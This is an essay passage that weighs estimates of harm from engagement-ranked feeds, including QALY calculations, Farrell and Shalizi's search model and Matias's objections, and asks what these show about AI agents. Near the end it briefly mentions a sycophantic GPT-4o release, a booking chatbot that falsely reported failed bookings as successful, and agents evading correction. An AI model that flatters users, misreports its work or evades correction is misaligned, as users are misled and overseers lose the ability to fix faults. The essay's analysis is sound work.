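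Vendrov and Nixon made a calculation of this kind with real usage figures. Facebook's users spent about a billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than a billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million. Vendrov and Nixon used a total of 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of use per year. They guessed that this time was 1% worse than it could be, which gave an annual loss of a million quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health). Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", and according to the essay, the true loss could be a hundred times higher or lower.

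The usage figures are solid enough, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the 1%. That figure also compares current recommenders with better-aligned ones, not with having none. A feed could leave people better off than no feed would and still "lose" a million years in this sense. Commenters also discussed the baseline. An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender guaranteed that people would rather have its suggestions than random ones. Another reader wasn't sure, and had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the reader wanted.

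Multiplying an estimated effect per person by a billion users also multiplies the estimate's error. Suppose an experiment with 5,000 people, half of them in a control group, finds that a feed lowers life satisfaction by 0.01 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.12 points to a gain of 0.10.

| | Per person | Across a billion people |
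|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | −0.01 | −10 million points |
| Lower end of interval | −0.12 | −120 million points |
| Upper end of interval | +0.10 | +100 million points |

The table as a whole doesn't show whether the feed does harm or good, although the first row alone would suggest a huge harm. Reliably telling an effect of 0.01 from zero would take about 630,000 people in each group.

Even an exact average would not show how the harm is distributed. An average loss of 0.01 points could mean that everyone is very slightly worse off, or that 51% of users lose half a point and 49% gain half a point. In the second case, 510 million people are noticeably worse off, and the best response would be to find out who they are rather than to change the feed for everyone.

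Shah thinks the same problem affects attempts to improve feeds. Feeds reach so many people that any change matters, but without a clear problem to solve, nobody knows whether a given change would help or hurt, which Shah calls "huge sign uncertainty". For example, people might ask a recommender that takes plain-language requests for proof that their opponents are terrible. If a change is equally likely to do 10 million points of good or harm, its expected value is zero, however many people use the feed. Raising the chance of a good outcome to 55% raises the expected value to one million points. Vendrov replied that some changes, such as optimising for what users endorse on reflection, would probably help in most cases.

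### An internet without engagement ranking

Some of the harm that people attribute to feed algorithms might have happened without them. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue this in *Bias, Skew, and Search Engines Are Sufficient to Explain Online Toxicity* (2024). They imagine an internet that stopped changing in about 2012, with search engines and user-written posts but no machine-learned feeds. Drawing on psychological research, they assume that people mostly look for reasons to believe what they already want to believe. People publish and link to the reasons they like, and because search engines rank pages by links, popular rationalisations become easier to find.

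Their model adds one dissatisfied person at a time. With probability ρ, the newcomer joins an existing group of people who share a rationalisation, and bigger groups attract newcomers in proportion to their size. Otherwise the newcomer starts a new group. For large k, the share of groups with k members is roughly proportional to

k^−(1 + 1/ρ)

With ρ = 2/3, the value in Farrell and Shalizi's illustration, groups ten times as large are about 300 times as rare, but some very large groups are still possible. If the same million people lived in a thousand separate towns of a thousand, no group could have more than a thousand members. Farrell and Shalizi think pre-internet dissent was closer to the separate towns, scattered among small groups that partly cancelled one another out.

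The conclusion that a few groups absorb most of the searchers holds in the model only if ρ is high. The table shows how many groups a million searchers form and how many searchers end up in the first group on average.

| ρ | Groups | Share of searchers in the first group |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 333,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 50,000 | 51% |

Farrell and Shalizi don't measure ρ. They say better search engines raised it, and a ranked feed that introduces people to like-minded groups could raise it further. Raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.95 would roughly double the first group's share. So the model shows that large communities built on false beliefs can form without engagement ranking, but it can't show how much ranking adds. Farrell and Shalizi accept that ranking may make things worse.

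Shalizi extended the argument in *The Distortion Is Inherent in the Signal* (2025). A few people write most of the posts, a few people have most of the followers, and people who write a lot tend to have unusual preoccupations. Suppose 99 people post once a day to 100 followers each, and one person posts 50 times a day to 10,000 followers. That person accounts for 98% of the posts in followers' feeds, even if every feed is chronological.

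Farrell thinks the main damage is to people's understanding of what others think. "This isn't brainwashing", he writes in a passage excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*. Someone could keep all their own opinions and still come to believe, wrongly, that half the country holds the views of its most prolific posters.

### Matias's objections

Nate Matias, who studies online communities, also dislikes the habit of blaming algorithms for polarisation, but he objected to Farrell and Shalizi's article on four grounds. Farrell (2024) reports and answers these objections in *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy*.

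Matias objected to the word "toxicity", which has no agreed definition and can help people avoid harder debates about democracy. Farrell conceded that they should have been more specific. Matias also read the article as assuming that many small groups are more toxic than a few large ones. Farrell replied that they believe the opposite, because large groups allow deranged beliefs to spread.

A third objection, from Matias, was that talk of polarisation and group size avoids talk of racism, sexism and inequality. Matias drew on Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor, who argue that polarisation may be a necessary result of efforts to achieve democracy. Farrell largely agreed, but said that democracy also needs some shared beliefs, such as that the loser of an election will leave office. If some polarisation comes from people demanding equal rights, anyone estimating harm can't simply count a rise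 in polarisation as damage.

Matias's last objection was that the model is misleadingly simple and needs more empirical work. Farrell defended its basis in psychology but said he would accept the description "severely empirically limited". This objection matters most here because the dispute is about how much engagement ranking contributes, and the model includes no data on that. A reader of Farrell's post also objected that plain search should turn up evidence against a view as easily as evidence for it, unless people's views are already too fixed for evidence to matter. In that case, the model doesn't explain how people came to hold those views.

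### What carries over from feeds to agents

Feeds may seem to reveal little about general agents if reach, business incentives and human psychology explain most of the harm. Good evidence supports the role of incentives. In early 2021, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Facebook trained a model to identify posts that users considered "bad for the world" and ranked them lower. Objectionable content fell, but users opened the app less often, so people at Facebook chose to launch a weaker version, although the ranker would have worked with either.

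But companies that sell agents have incentives and reach too. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users liked it in short tests. Russell worries that if hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every day, a slight slant in the answers could gradually make the public more hostile to China, say, and war more likely. That harm would come from the chatbots' reach and wouldn't require them to plan anything.

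Feeds are therefore useful evidence of how companies behave when a profitable measure conflicts with what users want, and of how hard it can be to foresee harm at this scale. In a thread posted as natematias, Matias suggests that people who make algorithms think about individual situations, while their critics think about trends across a population. For instance, harassment on Reddit was rampant but might still be hard to predict in any individual case.

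These lessons from feeds apply to general agents. But feeds are a poor example of machines beginning to escape human control, because Facebook's staff could change the reshare weight whenever they chose. They struggled to work out what to change it to and to accept the downsides of changing it.

### Which harms grow with foresight

| Harm | Does it need foresight? | What its size depends on |
|---|---|---|
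| Time people regret spending | No | Hours of use, and how far clicks differ from considered wishes |
| Exposure to hostile posts | No | The value model's weights and the supply of posts |
| A false picture of what others think | No | How unequally people post and attract followers |
| Tastes that drift | No, but foresight can speed it up or slow it down | How strongly posts change people, and which changes pay |
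| Deliberate preference change | Yes, when it costs engagement at first | Reward horizon, strength of influence, and data |
| Evading correction | Yes | Foresight, knowledge of the overseers, and means to act against them |

Replacing a long-horizon ranker with a myopic one would not fix any of the first three harms. A platform would do better to change the weights, ask users what they want, or limit how often one account can appear. A shorter horizon does help against deliberate preference change.

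The fact that a harm takes foresight to cause doesn't make it larger. A planner that slightly strengthens a billion people's taste for cooking videos may do less damage than a myopic ranker that shows them furious arguments every day. Deception doesn't always need much foresight. For example, Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had gone through.

Evading correction differs from other harms because it can make all of them last longer. As a made-up example, a fault that wastes a million hours of users' time a day wastes 30 million hours if staff fix it after a month, and 3.65 billion if they can't fix it for ten years. A feed ranker can't deliberately cause such a delay because it can only order posts. An agent that can run programs and send messages might be able to, but experiments on feeds can't show whether it would.
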